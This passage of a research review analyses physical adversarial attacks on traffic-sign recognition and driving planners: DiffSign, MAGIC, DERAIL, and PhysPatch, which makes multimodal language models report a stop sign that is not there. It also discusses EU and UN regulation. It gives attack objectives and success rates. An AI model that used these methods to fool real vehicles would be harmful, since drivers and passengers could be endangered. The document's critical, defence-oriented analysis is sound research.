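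This only partly supports the explanation. Most of the difference comes from DALL-E 2's pictures, on which the second classifier's score fell by 36 points more than the first's. The gap was 6 points for each of the other two generators. The second classifier still labelled most of the altered pictures "stop sign", perhaps because it relied on something visible that the requests did not change, such as a flat panel on a post.

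Sato and colleagues also tested whether the attack works because generators and detectors learn from the same photographs. They split three small image collections in half, trained a diffusion model on each half, and compared classifiers trained on the same half as the diffusion model with classifiers trained on the other half. Accuracy differed by at most seven percentage points, so shared photographs do not appear to be the main cause. But the collections consist of tiny pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and the group says its evidence does not settle the cause.

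### What 82 people saw

If people also take a picture for a stop sign, it is just a fake sign, so Sato and colleagues asked 82 people in the United States whether each of a series of pictures contained a stop sign. Only 7% said yes when DeepFloyd IF had changed the text on the sign.

The 88% detection rate and the finding that 93% of people did not see a stop sign come from different sets of pictures, although the paper combines them to describe an attack that fools detectors but not most people. The 88% covers all 50 pictures that DeepFloyd IF made with changed text. Participants saw three pictures for each type of request, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector.

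Only 65% of participants said yes to photographs of real stop signs, and 56% to unaltered generated ones. Some may have suspected a trick or been unsure whether a picture of a sign counted. The drop from 56% to 7% is still large, but a driver who expects real signs might say yes more often.

Sato and colleagues call their pictures stealthy because people do not take them for stop signs. This is a weaker claim than saying that people would not notice them, and the survey did not ask whether the pictures looked ordinary. A red octagon with the wrong word on it, for example, might fool nobody and still draw drivers' attention.

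### Eleven prints and a Tesla

The group printed 11 pictures on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for eight of them. The group hadn't adjusted the pictures to Tesla's software. COCO's lack of road signs other than stop signs can't easily explain the car's errors, because its system was built for real roads.

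The 73% success rate comes from a favourable selection of only 11 pictures, which Sato and colleagues chose because other detectors, especially YOLOv5, gave them high scores. Their supplement shows the pictures that worked and the three that did not. Two of the successful pictures did not look much like stop signs, although Google Duet had made them from a plain request for one, with no feature changed. The only print from DeepFloyd IF failed, although in most of the laboratory tests its pictures had been detected more often than those from the other generators.

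The prints worked less well at other distances, and the group concluded that they may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. But if a car uses spatial memorization, a false stop sign might need to work at only one point as the car approaches.

### Fitting the picture to the street

Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, found that these pictures are less effective in a realistic setting. When they pasted Sato's pictures into a photograph of a street, YOLOv5 detected fewer stop signs than when the pictures were on a black background. For small pictures, the result also depended heavily on their position.

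Their program, MAGIC, uses three agents built on a language model that can interpret images. One agent writes the prompt for the image generator. Another chooses a plausible place and size for the picture, such as an advertising board. The third runs the target detector, rates how natural the result looks and proposes changes until the picture fools the detector and looks natural enough.

Across six driving scenes, MAGIC's pictures fooled three detectors 79% to 91% of the time on average. The best of Sato's pictures, positioned by the same placement agent, reached 44% to 56%. The comparison favours MAGIC because its third agent keeps revising a picture until it fools the detector, while Sato's pictures were not revised this way. In one scene, the third agent raised the success rate from 5% to 81%. MAGIC's own language-model judge gave the pictures high naturalness scores, which don't show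 that people would find them natural. In a small physical test, three printed pictures at two roadside locations all fooled YOLOv10.

### Two aims in one search

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that uses a detector's gradients to guide a diffusion model. The attacker chooses the sign the detector should report and a disguise, such as a logo or graffiti. The attack adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise and part of its text guidance instead of the pixels, so the result remains a picture the model could have generated.

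Let *x* be the picture, pasted into a photograph of a road, and *d* a written description of the disguise. The search minimises

$$L = \Big[1-\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(d)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\;\theta-c_j)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the similarity loss, which uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, *E_I*, and the other converts a text into a list of the same length, *E_T*. The cosine is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, so the loss is small when the picture fits the description.

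The prompt that guides the diffusion model mentions both the sign and the disguise, but the similarity loss compares the picture with a description of the disguise alone. This makes the picture look more like the logo or graffiti and discourages features that would reveal the sign to a person, such as the word "STOP".

The other part is the detection loss, where *c*ⱼ is the detector's confidence that box *j* contains the target sign and θ is the confidence at which it reports one. If θ is 0.5, a box with a confidence of 0.2 adds 0.09 to the sum, one with 0.4 adds 0.01, and one with 0.6 adds nothing. Raising a box's confidence above θ doesn't lower the loss any further, so further changes to the picture can go toward improving the disguise.

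Text-to-image models tend to draw whole scenes, and an early version of the search produced false signs scattered around the background. DiffSign therefore crops the picture to its main object once the detector recognises that object as the target sign. The detection loss also counts only the boxes that best match the object's position. Without this filter, the success rate against stop-sign detection fell to 19.2%.

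Removing the detection loss cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. Removing the similarity loss left the success rate about the same, but many of the pictures then contained the word "STOP", so this loss mainly helps disguise the attack.

Chinese speed limit signs were also difficult because the diffusion model had learned little about them. Starting from random noise, the attack succeeded only 14.6% of the time. In one picture, the detector misread a robot's leg joints as a speed limit sign. Starting from a picture of a real speed limit sign and replacing its number with the disguise raised the success rate to 82.5%. Part of the increase may come from features of the real sign that remain in the new picture.

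### Outdoor tests and other detectors

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60 cm by 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from several angles and from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector reported the intended sign.

| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

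The overall success rate was 83.3%, but it differed clearly between the two signs. The false speed limit worked almost everywhere, while the false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of the frames at night. The paper argues that spatial memorization would turn even this night-time result into a 100% success rate on a car. This is reasonable, since the formula for five independent moments gives 96%, but the group did not test it on a car at night.

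The posters were designed using YOLOv5 as the surrogate model, but they also fooled other detectors. On a sunny day, with the camera facing the poster, six other detectors reported the false stop sign in an average of 89% of frames, ranging from 64% for YOLOv4 to 100% for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv4 reported the sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames beyond 25 metres.

A digital test compared DiffSign with earlier attacks by pasting each false stop sign into 1,000 scenes and running eight detectors on the images. The next table shows the surrogate detector separately from the other seven.

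| Attack | Surrogate model | Other seven, average | All eight, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural diffusion, without "STOP" | 8.3% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Natural diffusion, with "STOP" | 39.9% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 98.6% | 5.4% | 17.0% |
| DiffSign | 82.2% | 82.8% | 82.7% |

DiffSign's average is 5.4 times that of the natural diffusion attack without the word (3.6 times according to the paper's introduction) and 4.9 times that of *Seeing isn't Believing*. Its performance on other detectors is more impressive than either ratio, since its success rate didn't drop there, while the older attack almost stopped working.

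The older attack may have faced harder conditions here than in other tests, since it transferred far better in the outdoor videos of Wang, Xie and colleagues. DiffSign's results also depended on the set-up. Against the detector DETR, it succeeded in 99% of sunny outdoor frames but only 42% of digital scenes.

Ma and colleagues say it is poorly understood why DiffSign transfers well between detectors. A plausible explanation is that different detectors learn the same broad features of a sign, such as its outline and colours, and that DiffSign keeps enough of them. The fine patterns in a pixel-by-pixel attack may exploit weaknesses specific to one detector.

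### Two production cars

Ma and colleagues tested production cars from two leading brands, which they did not name. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so they mainly tried to make the cars detect a false 5 km/h speed limit sign. They also tried a false "Children Crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, they placed each picture straight ahead of the car or off to one side and drove past it ten times, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive, they moved the car away and made sure that the sign was no longer in its memory.

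The intended sign appeared in 97% of drives. The main text gives ten runs per scenario but not the number of scenarios or the results for each one. The 97% could therefore mean 29 of 30 drives or 58 of 60. It is also unclear whether the failures all involved the same car, sign or position.

Even so, DiffSign did far better than the hiding attacks on the parking structure, nearly all of which failed. Some of the difference comes from testing an appearing attack instead of a hiding attack. The two studies also used different attacks and may have used different cars, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from DiffSign itself. Testing an older appearing attack on the same two cars would have helped to separate these factors.

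A simpler control would have been a speed limit sign with a blank centre or an arbitrary drawing in place of the number. If the cars had reported a limit of 5 km/h for that too, the search would have added little. If they had ignored it, the result would be much stronger evidence for the method. The test also measured only what the cars displayed, and a car that displays a lower limit may not slow down.

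### Ten simulated drives

Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a car with a complete driving system approached the false stop sign ten times from random starting positions. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for the two natural diffusion pictures or the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. DiffSign's true success rate could be lower than 100%, since an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten runs about one time in 20. But the difference from the other attacks is too large to be chance.

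The group attributes that difference mainly to distance. In a separate outdoor comparison using YOLOv3, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres, but *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only from about 15 metres, even though it was designed to fool that detector. A late detection may be enough to put a sign on the dashboard, but it leaves the driving system too little time to respond, so an appearing attack needs a longer range to make a car stop.

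### Artwork or a strange sign

In the survey, 121 people said whether each picture contained a real sign of the given type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. A good disguise should get few yes answers to the first question and many to the second.

| Picture | Real sign? | Likely in daily life? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported |
| Natural diffusion, without "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
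| Natural diffusion, with "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 21% | 12% |
| Jia and colleagues | not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign did no better than *Seeing isn't Believing* on the first question, but it scored 41% on the second, compared with 12% to 18% for the other attacks that people did not usually take for real signs. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher score to elements such as pandas, which make the pictures resemble everyday artwork.

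But only 41% of participants expected to come across such a picture. DiffSign looks less strange than its rivals, but this doesn't establish that it looks ordinary. The survey gives no score for real signs or street art on this question, so it is hard to tell how far 41% falls short of what a convincing disguise would score.

The attack can still work if the picture looks unusual. Someone who has never seen a panda on a sign might still dismiss it as a joke or an advertisement. To measure that, the survey would have needed to ask what people thought the picture was for, or whether they would report it. A driver who glances at the picture from a moving car might also react differently from a participant who studies it on a screen.

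The only attack with a higher score for daily life was the natural diffusion picture with the word "STOP", which 68% of participants took for a real sign. This suggests that looking ordinary conflicts with not being mistaken for a real sign. Real stop signs are the most ordinary objects that look like stop signs, so a picture different enough to avoid confusing people may start to look odd.

About a fifth of participants (21%) mistook the picture for a real sign. A driver who made the same mistake might think the car had responded correctly and have no reason to override it.

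### What people read and what detectors read

DiffSign depends on people and detectors using different features. To examine this, Ma and colleagues removed one feature of a stop sign at a time, made three attack pictures for each case, and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign. The table compares their results with those of Sato and colleagues for DeepFloyd IF. Each figure is the share of cases in which people or detectors reported a stop sign.

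| Feature removed | People, Sato | Detectors, Sato | People, Ma | Detectors, Ma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 98% | not reported | not reported |
| Shape | 19% | 66% | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 11% | 88% | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 7% | 88% | 19% | 82% |
| Surface pattern | 25% | 82% | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 8% | 32% | 16% | 54% |

In both studies, text produced the widest gap between people and detectors. When the word "STOP" was absent, few people saw a stop sign, but detectors reported one in more than 80% of cases.

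Detectors depended more on shape than on colour or text. In the DiffSign paper's table, the attack succeeded 62% of the time without the shape, 69% without the colour and 82% without the text. The paper states that removing shape or colour "significantly increases" the attack's success, but the table shows the opposite.

The evidence that people rely *mainly* on text is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In Sato's survey, changing only the colour reduced recognition almost as much as changing only the text, and each figure is based on three pictures. A safer reading is that people expect every feature to be right, while detectors usually accept a sign with one feature wrong.

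The two columns for detectors also measure different things. Sato's pictures came straight from the generator, so they show how detectors respond when a feature is missing. DiffSign's search had already adjusted its pictures to fool a detector, so its figures show how well the attack can make up for the missing feature.

It makes sense that detectors neglect the word on a stop sign. Nearly every red octagon in their training images says "STOP", so the shape and colour are enough to identify the sign, and from far away the letters cover only a few pixels. Sato and colleagues suggest checking detections with a text-reading program. In their test, it caught 92% of DeepFloyd IF's pictures with changed text and raised false alarms in 4% of cases, but it caught as few as 40% of pictures when one of the other features was missing.

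Speed-limit signs are harder to explain because signs for different limits share a shape and colours, so a detector has to use the number to tell them apart. DiffSign still made both a laboratory detector and production cars report a limit of 5 km/h from pictures designed to hide that number from people. The feature-removal test covered only stop signs, so it does not show what those systems used instead of the number.

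## From a misread sign to a wrong manoeuvre

The tests on production cars measured what each car displayed, not how it moved. How a misread sign affects a car's movement depends on what the manufacturer has connected to sign recognition. In some cars, sign recognition controls only a dashboard symbol, while in others it can also reduce engine power or apply the brakes.

### Speed limits

If a car only displays the speed limit, a false sign does harm only when the driver trusts the display over what they see on the road. New cars in the European Union do more than display the limit. All of them had to have intelligent speed assistance by 2024, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, a notice from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group.

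The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. Each system must show the driver the speed limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or try to keep the car within it. A warning system might sound an alarm or push the accelerator back against the driver's foot. A speed control system reduces engine power. In cars and light vans it may also brake at up to 3 m/s², less than half the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road.

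Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway mistakes a roadside picture for a 30 km/h sign. At the maximum permitted deceleration, it would need more than nine seconds and about 200 metres to slow to 30 km/h. The driver could override the system at any point by pressing the accelerator harder. The traffic behind would have some time to react, but a car driving at 30 km/h on a motorway for no visible reason is still dangerous.

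A false high limit has less effect. If a moth made the car read a 30 sign as an 80, speed assistance would stop warning or restraining a driver who was already going too fast, but it would not accelerate the car. Cruise control could accelerate it, but according to *Speed Assist*, a page in Tesla's Model 3 manual, the driver has to touch the displayed limit to make it the new cruising speed.

To pass the EU's approval tests, a system must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance driven. The tests count only signs that have no significant damage from fading or vandalism and are not covered by anything such as foliage, snow or dirt. That is understandable for a driver aid, but approval therefore does not show that a system can resist disguised attacks. In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission mentions vandalised and manipulated signs and concludes that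 the driver is always responsible for obeying the traffic rules, and that the system only assists as best it can.

### When the camera and the map disagree

Many cars also store speed limits in a map. According to the same preamble, a real sign with a number on it should always take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This makes sense because roadworks can change a limit overnight, long before anyone updates the map. The principle also determines which attacks a map can stop. The table assumes a road with a limit of 50 km/h, a correct map and a car that follows this principle.

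| Attack | Camera reads | Map contains | Car uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign hidden | nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Real sign changed to 80 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| False 30 sign added | 30 | 50 | 30 |

The map protects only against the hiding attack, which was already the hardest kind to carry out on a car with spatial memorization. The principle covers only real signs, but a car whose camera has been fooled cannot distinguish a real sign from a falsely detected one.

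Manufacturers may not all follow it, since a preamble explains the aims of an EU law and does not bind anyone by itself. An older version of Tesla's *Speed Assist*, for the Model S, describes comparing the signs that the camera detects with GPS data, and using the GPS data alone where there are no signs. The car might use the comparison to reject an implausible sign, or just to prefer the sign to an old map entry. In the newer manual, Tesla warns that the stored limits may be incorrect or outdated, which is a good reason not to choose the map over the sign every time.

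A car could accept a lower speed limit from a sign at once, since slowing down is usually the safer mistake, but require confirmation before accepting a higher one. This would block the moth that turns 30 into 80, but not a false 30 sign on a motorway, where slowing down is itself dangerous.

### Cars that stop for signs

Partly automated cars can also act on stop signs. *About Self-Driving*, from a Tesla Model S manual, describes a camera-based feature that slows and stops the car for traffic lights and stop signs. *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, a Tesla page for European customers, states that the driver must actively supervise this feature.

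According to an older Model Y manual, Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* works as described only if cruise control or automatic steering is on and the cameras can detect a traffic light, a stop sign or a road marking. Camera detection is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient, because the car could still check a map before stopping.

An attacker who hides the sign may also have to deal with the line painted on the road, and a map can provide a further backup. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) reports that a Tesla would slow and stop at a T-junction it knew about only from map data. That was an early version of the feature, and newer software may work differently.

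These backups help against a missing stop sign. A false one is harder to rule out because, as with speed limits, a real temporary sign at roadworks is not on the map either. In simulation, a car stopped for every DiffSign picture, which shows what could happen if the software accepts such a sign. The test that Sato and colleagues ran on a Tesla does not show whether the car would stop, because it covered only the display.

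The driver is the remaining safeguard and can still read the real sign during a disguised attack, but must also notice that the car is not responding to it. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice this and brake travels 21 metres in that time.

### Vehicles without a driver

A driverless taxi has no one to override it, so its sources of information besides cameras matter more. Such vehicles typically combine cameras with detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses. Lidar can confirm that a flat panel stands beside the road, but it is poorly suited to reading the print on it. It would help more against an attack that makes a vehicle ignore a solid obstacle than against one that makes it misread a sign.

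A detailed map should make a permanent stop sign difficult to hide, and it could raise doubts about a new one. The vehicle still needs a rule for when to obey a sign that is missing from the map. If it ignores all such signs, it will drive through roadworks at the wrong speed, but if it obeys them all, a poster can stop it. A second sensor does not automatically provide an independent check either. In their survey of robot safety, Li and colleagues name the fragility of systems that combine several sensors as an overlooked problem. None of the production-car tests described above used a driverless taxi, so their success rates should not be applied to one.

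### PhysPatch: a stop sign in a model's answer

Newer driving software may not have a separate sign reader. In some research systems, a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes the scene and recommends an action. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make such models report a stop sign that was not there.

The attack starts from a photograph of a street and optimises a patch's position, shape and content:

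1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into numbered regions. GPT-4o then picks the one best suited to a painted advertisement, such as the side of a parked van.
2. The program places a bell-shaped hill of numbers over the centre of that region. The patch covers every pixel where the hill is higher than a threshold.
3. It adjusts the pixels inside the patch so that surrogate models find the photograph more like a picture of a stop sign.
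4. It raises the hill wherever the gradient indicates that covering a pixel would help, and raises the threshold slightly. The patch shrinks towards the most useful pixels until it fills about 1% of the photograph.

The threshold starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.002 per step. A pixel where the hill is 0.7 high therefore drops out after about 50 steps, unless the gradient has raised it.

The surrogates are three versions of CLIP's image network. Let *x′* be the photograph with the patch and *x\** the picture of the stop sign. For each surrogate *i*, let *gᵢ* be a list of numbers that summarises a whole picture, and *hᵢ* a condensed description of its parts. The search minimises

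$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[1-\cos(g_i(x'),g_i(x^*))\big]+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[1-\cos(h_i(x'),h_i(x^*))\big]$$

The descriptions of the parts are long and repetitive. The program condenses them by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of numbers as a ranked sum of simple patterns, and keeps the ten strongest. (The printed algorithm moves up the slope of this loss, which would make the photograph less like a stop sign. It should move down.)

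The adjustable shape and the decomposition each added little to the attack's success rate. On GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded in 40.3% of 992 photographs, compared with 37.9% when a fixed square was used and 38.8% without the decomposition.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier. They asked each one what the vehicle should do next: brake, accelerate, turn left, turn right or go straight. An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer attributed the action to a stop sign. Success rates ranged from 10.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-max to 38.5% for LLaVA. These rates are high for models the attacker could not inspect, but the models were answering questions about single photographs, not controlling a vehicle. The group also left out language models built specifically for driving, reasoning that they work only in narrow settings. Guo and colleagues therefore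 overstate their results when they refer to attacks on "autonomous driving systems".

For the physical test, the group printed patches for ten scenes, photographed them in place and tested four models on the photographs. The digital patches had succeeded in 15 of the 40 combinations of scene and model, and the printed ones succeeded in 8. The drop may be partly due to how faint the patches are. In the digital tests, no colour value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 255, which is less than the average printing error that Sharif and colleagues measured. Guo and colleagues added terms for smoothness and printability before printing, which may have helped some of the patches work.

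This limit also makes PhysPatch a slightly altered copy of the surface beneath it, closer to an imperceptible attack confined to one region than to a typical patch. In a test on 100 photographs, quadrupling the limit raised the success rate on GPT-4o only from 36% to 41%.

The group used three automatic measures of image quality to judge whether the patches looked natural, and did not ask any viewers. PhysPatch beat eight other attacks on these measures, but all the patches were so small that at least 99% of each picture was unchanged, which would give almost any patch a good score. The measures also cannot show whether someone standing beside the van would notice a printed rectangle on its door.

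### DERAIL: choosing the wrong path

Other new driving models produce a path directly from camera images. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these planners with DERAIL, which uses a patch on another vehicle, so no sign is misread.

All four planners use a network to convert the camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. They then score a fixed set of possible paths and pick the one with the highest score. The number of paths ranges from 20 in DiffusionDrive, which also refines them with two steps of a diffusion model, to 16,384 in another planner. None of the four checks the chosen path for collisions afterwards.

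The attacker only has to change which path scores highest. Suppose staying behind the car in front scores 2.0 and advances the vehicle by 10 metres, while driving on scores 1.9 and advances it by 30 metres. If a patch raises the score for driving on to 2.1, the planner switches from the safe path to the dangerous one.

Because the choice jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of the moth's position. DERAIL gets round this by replacing the chosen path with an average of all the paths *p*, weighted by their scores *s*:

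$$\hat{p}=\sum_{v}\frac{e^{\beta s_v}}{\sum_u e^{\beta s_u}}\,p_v$$

With β at 1, the average advance in the example is 19.5 metres before the change and 20.5 metres after it. The average rises smoothly as the second score rises, so the attack can follow the gradient even before the planner's choice changes.

The attack then pushes the average path towards bad driving. Let *xₜ* and *yₜ* be its forward and sideways positions at step *t* of *T*, and *dₜ* the distance covered in that step. DERAIL maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

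$$\begin{aligned} L_{forward} &= \tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_t x_t-\gamma\sum_t|y_t| \\ L_{edge} &= \tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_t|y_t|+\mu\max_t|y_t| \\ L_{brake} &= -\tfrac{1}{T-1}\textstyle\sum_t d_t+\lambda\sum_t(d_t-d_{t-1})^2 \end{aligned}$$

The first term rewards driving straight ahead regardless of traffic, the second rewards swerving, and the third rewards sudden braking. The terms partly conflict. In a digital test, dropping the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners.

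The patch starts as random noise and can take any colours. The program pastes it onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away, at half the vehicle's apparent height and width. On the back of an ordinary car, it would measure roughly 90 by 75 cm. The next table shows how often the planned path led to a collision or an unsafe time-to-collision, meaning that the vehicle came too close to hitting another at its current speed.

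| Planner | Collision, no patch | Collision, DERAIL | Unsafe time, no patch | Unsafe time, random patch | Unsafe time, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 13.6% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The random patch is a useful control. It did little harm to any of the planners, so the damage to DiffusionDrive comes mostly from the pattern and not from covering part of a car. The paper's "attack success rate" is much less useful because it counts any drop in the driving score as a success, however small. By that measure, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time.

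GTRS-DP barely reacted to the patch, but that does not make it robust. When the attack could instead make faint changes to the whole front-camera image, GTRS-DP had the highest collision rate of the four planners, at 50.7%. It also performed worst without any attack.

Several test conditions favoured the attacker. The attack was white-box. According to the appendix, the group trained a patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, so the results do not show how well a patch would work on a new street. The group did not print any patches, and its simulated distortions changed only geometry, not light or colour. The benchmark also follows each planned path to its end without new camera images, whereas a real vehicle keeps replanning. Replanning might correct a single mistake, but it would help less if the patch stayed in view on the car ahead.

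DERAIL does not disguise its patch. Its objective has no term for appearance, and its evaluation metrics all concern driving. A patch of optimised noise nearly a metre wide might pass for an advertisement on a van, but this would have to be tested with people. Disguising the patch would probably weaken the attack, as it did for patches that hide people from detectors.

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that commercial systems already use planners of this type, and cite Waymo's MotionDiffuser as an example. Their source is a 2023 conference paper on predicting how several road users will move, which is weak evidence about what Waymo's vehicles run. They recommend a separate check between the planner and the controls, based on geometry rather than learning. This check needs reliable obstacle positions. If those came from the same camera images, the patch might defeat both the planner and the check,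 so lidar is well suited to providing them.

### What regulators ask of manufacturers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity. In countries that apply it, manufacturers need approval under it for each type of vehicle. They must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect against them, test the protection, and keep monitoring for attacks once the vehicles are on the road.

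An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, but it does not include altered road signs. Most of the list concerns servers, software updates, wireless connections and data. The two closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. The example given for manipulation is a magnet held near a sensor on the gearbox. The prescribed countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which makes little sense for a sticker on a sign, since the attacker never touches the car.

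However, the list is only a minimum. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another countermeasure if the listed one does not fit. A manufacturer whose cars brake for signs would struggle to argue that a published and repeatedly tested attack on sign recognition is irrelevant. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors, which for a road sign could mean checking the camera against the map. But the regulation does not prescribe a test with altered signs or a maximum failure rate, so two manufacturers could treat the risk very differently and both gain approval.

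GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists two proposals from May 2026 for this regulation. They address other matters, namely equipment connected to a vehicle only for power and vehicles converted after manufacture.

A footnote in Regulation 155 lists three standards as examples of what approval authorities' experts should know. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that have no fault but do not perform well enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. A leaf that makes a classifier misread a sign would fall under ISO 21448 if the wind blew it there but under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone put it there, and the engineers responsible for each standard might work in different departments.

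The EU's rules on speed assistance place responsibility on the driver, which is not possible in a driverless taxi. They also allow speed assistance to switch itself off while an automated system controls the vehicle's speed, so they do not solve the problem.

### Recognising an attack on the road

The attacks described so far were all experiments, so they cannot show how often anyone tries one on a public road. Official records may not show it either. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report the results of their monitoring, including information on new attacks, to the approval authority or its technical service at least once a year, but it does not require anyone to publish the reports.

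A manufacturer would also have to recognise the attack first. Vehicles must provide data that helps investigators analyse attempted and successful attacks, but a log containing only "speed limit 80" would look the same whether the cause was a moth-shaped patch, a dirty lens or an ordinary error. Investigators would need the camera images from the approach, and preferably the sign itself before anyone cleaned it. Even with both, they might mistake a well-disguised patch for vandalism and record the crash as a recognition failure.

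## How disguise changes the threat and its detection

A disguised attack does not have to go unnoticed, so its perturbation can be much larger than that of an imperceptible attack. The larger size helps the perturbation survive being captured by a camera or played through a loudspeaker. Disguised attacks also fall outside the assumptions of many defences, which researchers designed for small changes or for patches that look like noise.

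### Measuring a large change

Take a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Yakura and colleagues used for their ImageNet tests, with brightness values from 0 to 1. Each pixel has three values, so the picture has 268,203. An imperceptible attack might change every value by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the scale of an 8-bit image. A moth patch of 64 by 64 pixels has only 12,288 values, but it can change each of them much more. If it changes every value by 0.4, the two L2 norms are

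$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{299\cdot 299\cdot 3}\approx 16.2\qquad\qquad 0.4\,\sqrt{64\cdot 64\cdot 3}\approx 44.3$$

| Measure | Small change everywhere | Moth patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 89,401 | 4,096 |
| Sum of all changes | 8,414 | 4,915 |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 0.031 | 0.4 |

The patch is almost three times as large as the faint change in L2 and about 13 times as large in L-infinity, but smaller by the other two measures, including the sum of changes. The sum matters because, in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation's effect is roughly that sum multiplied by the average weight. By this estimate, the faint change has the greater effect unless the patch covers inputs whose weights are at least 1.7 times the average. This helps explain why small moths worked only in particular spots. Lin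 and colleagues similarly say that a patch needs much stronger pixel changes to match an attack on the whole image.

### What the attacker gains and gives up

Disguise strengthens the attack mainly by letting the attacker keep enlarging the perturbation. With the same change of 0.4 per value, a moth of 128 by 128 pixels has a total change of 19,661, more than twice that of the faint perturbation. Yakura and colleagues note that small perturbations have already defeated many defences, so a method that permits large ones may make further attacks possible.

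A large change also survives better in the physical world. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to making the object, where the printer and paper matter, and to recording it, where light, distance and the camera matter. Sharif and colleagues measured an average printing error almost three times the faint perturbation's eight steps but less than a quarter of the patch's 102. Yuan and colleagues needed a far stronger perturbation for their altered songs to work when played through a loudspeaker than when supplied as a file.

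Realism usually reduces this strength, as it did with the dog and flower patches, but DiffSign's pictures transferred to other detectors better than pixel-by-pixel patterns did. Each picture took 27 minutes to make, compared with 47 for *Seeing isn't Believing* and 63 for the attack by Jia and colleagues. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma and colleagues explain that a diffusion model's pictures already withstand changes of view, so the search needs fewer simulated views.

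The attacker often has less choice about where to put a disguised patch, too. A moth has to sit on something outdoors, and the moths trained with learned placement worked mainly near one spot. An unconstrained patch can go wherever it fools the model, as long as nobody is there to object. A disguised object also stays behind for investigators to find, although some disguises, such as a leaf, make the attack easier to deny.

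An attacker who can alter the digital file itself, for instance by uploading a picture to a website, is often better off using a faint perturbation. It doesn't have to survive being printed and photographed, and a person who checks the picture sees nothing odd. A disguise is more useful when the attacker can only alter the physical sign or play sound near the microphone.

### The cases side by side

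The table sets out how the main attacks make and place their disguises, and who or what they were tried on.

| Disguise | Generator | Placement | Physical test | Test on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth on a stop sign (Yakura and colleagues) | GAN trained during the attack | Learned by PEPG, or random | None | None |
| Scrawl on a sign (Liu and colleagues) | GAN that alters a doodle | Brightest part of a Grad-CAM map | One real sign; accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2% | None by the group; viewers in a rival's test marked 89.9% of its patches |
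| Pattern on a sign's rim (Ji and colleagues) | Generator without a discriminator | Outer edge of the sign | Printed signs; 43% to 78% success | None |
| Dog on a T-shirt (Hu and colleagues) | Pretrained GAN, searched | On the wearer's chest | Detector found the wearer in 24% to 44% of cases | 24 viewers per survey; 62.5% to 75% called it natural |
| Leaf on a sign (Etim and Szefer) | None | Grid search | None | None |
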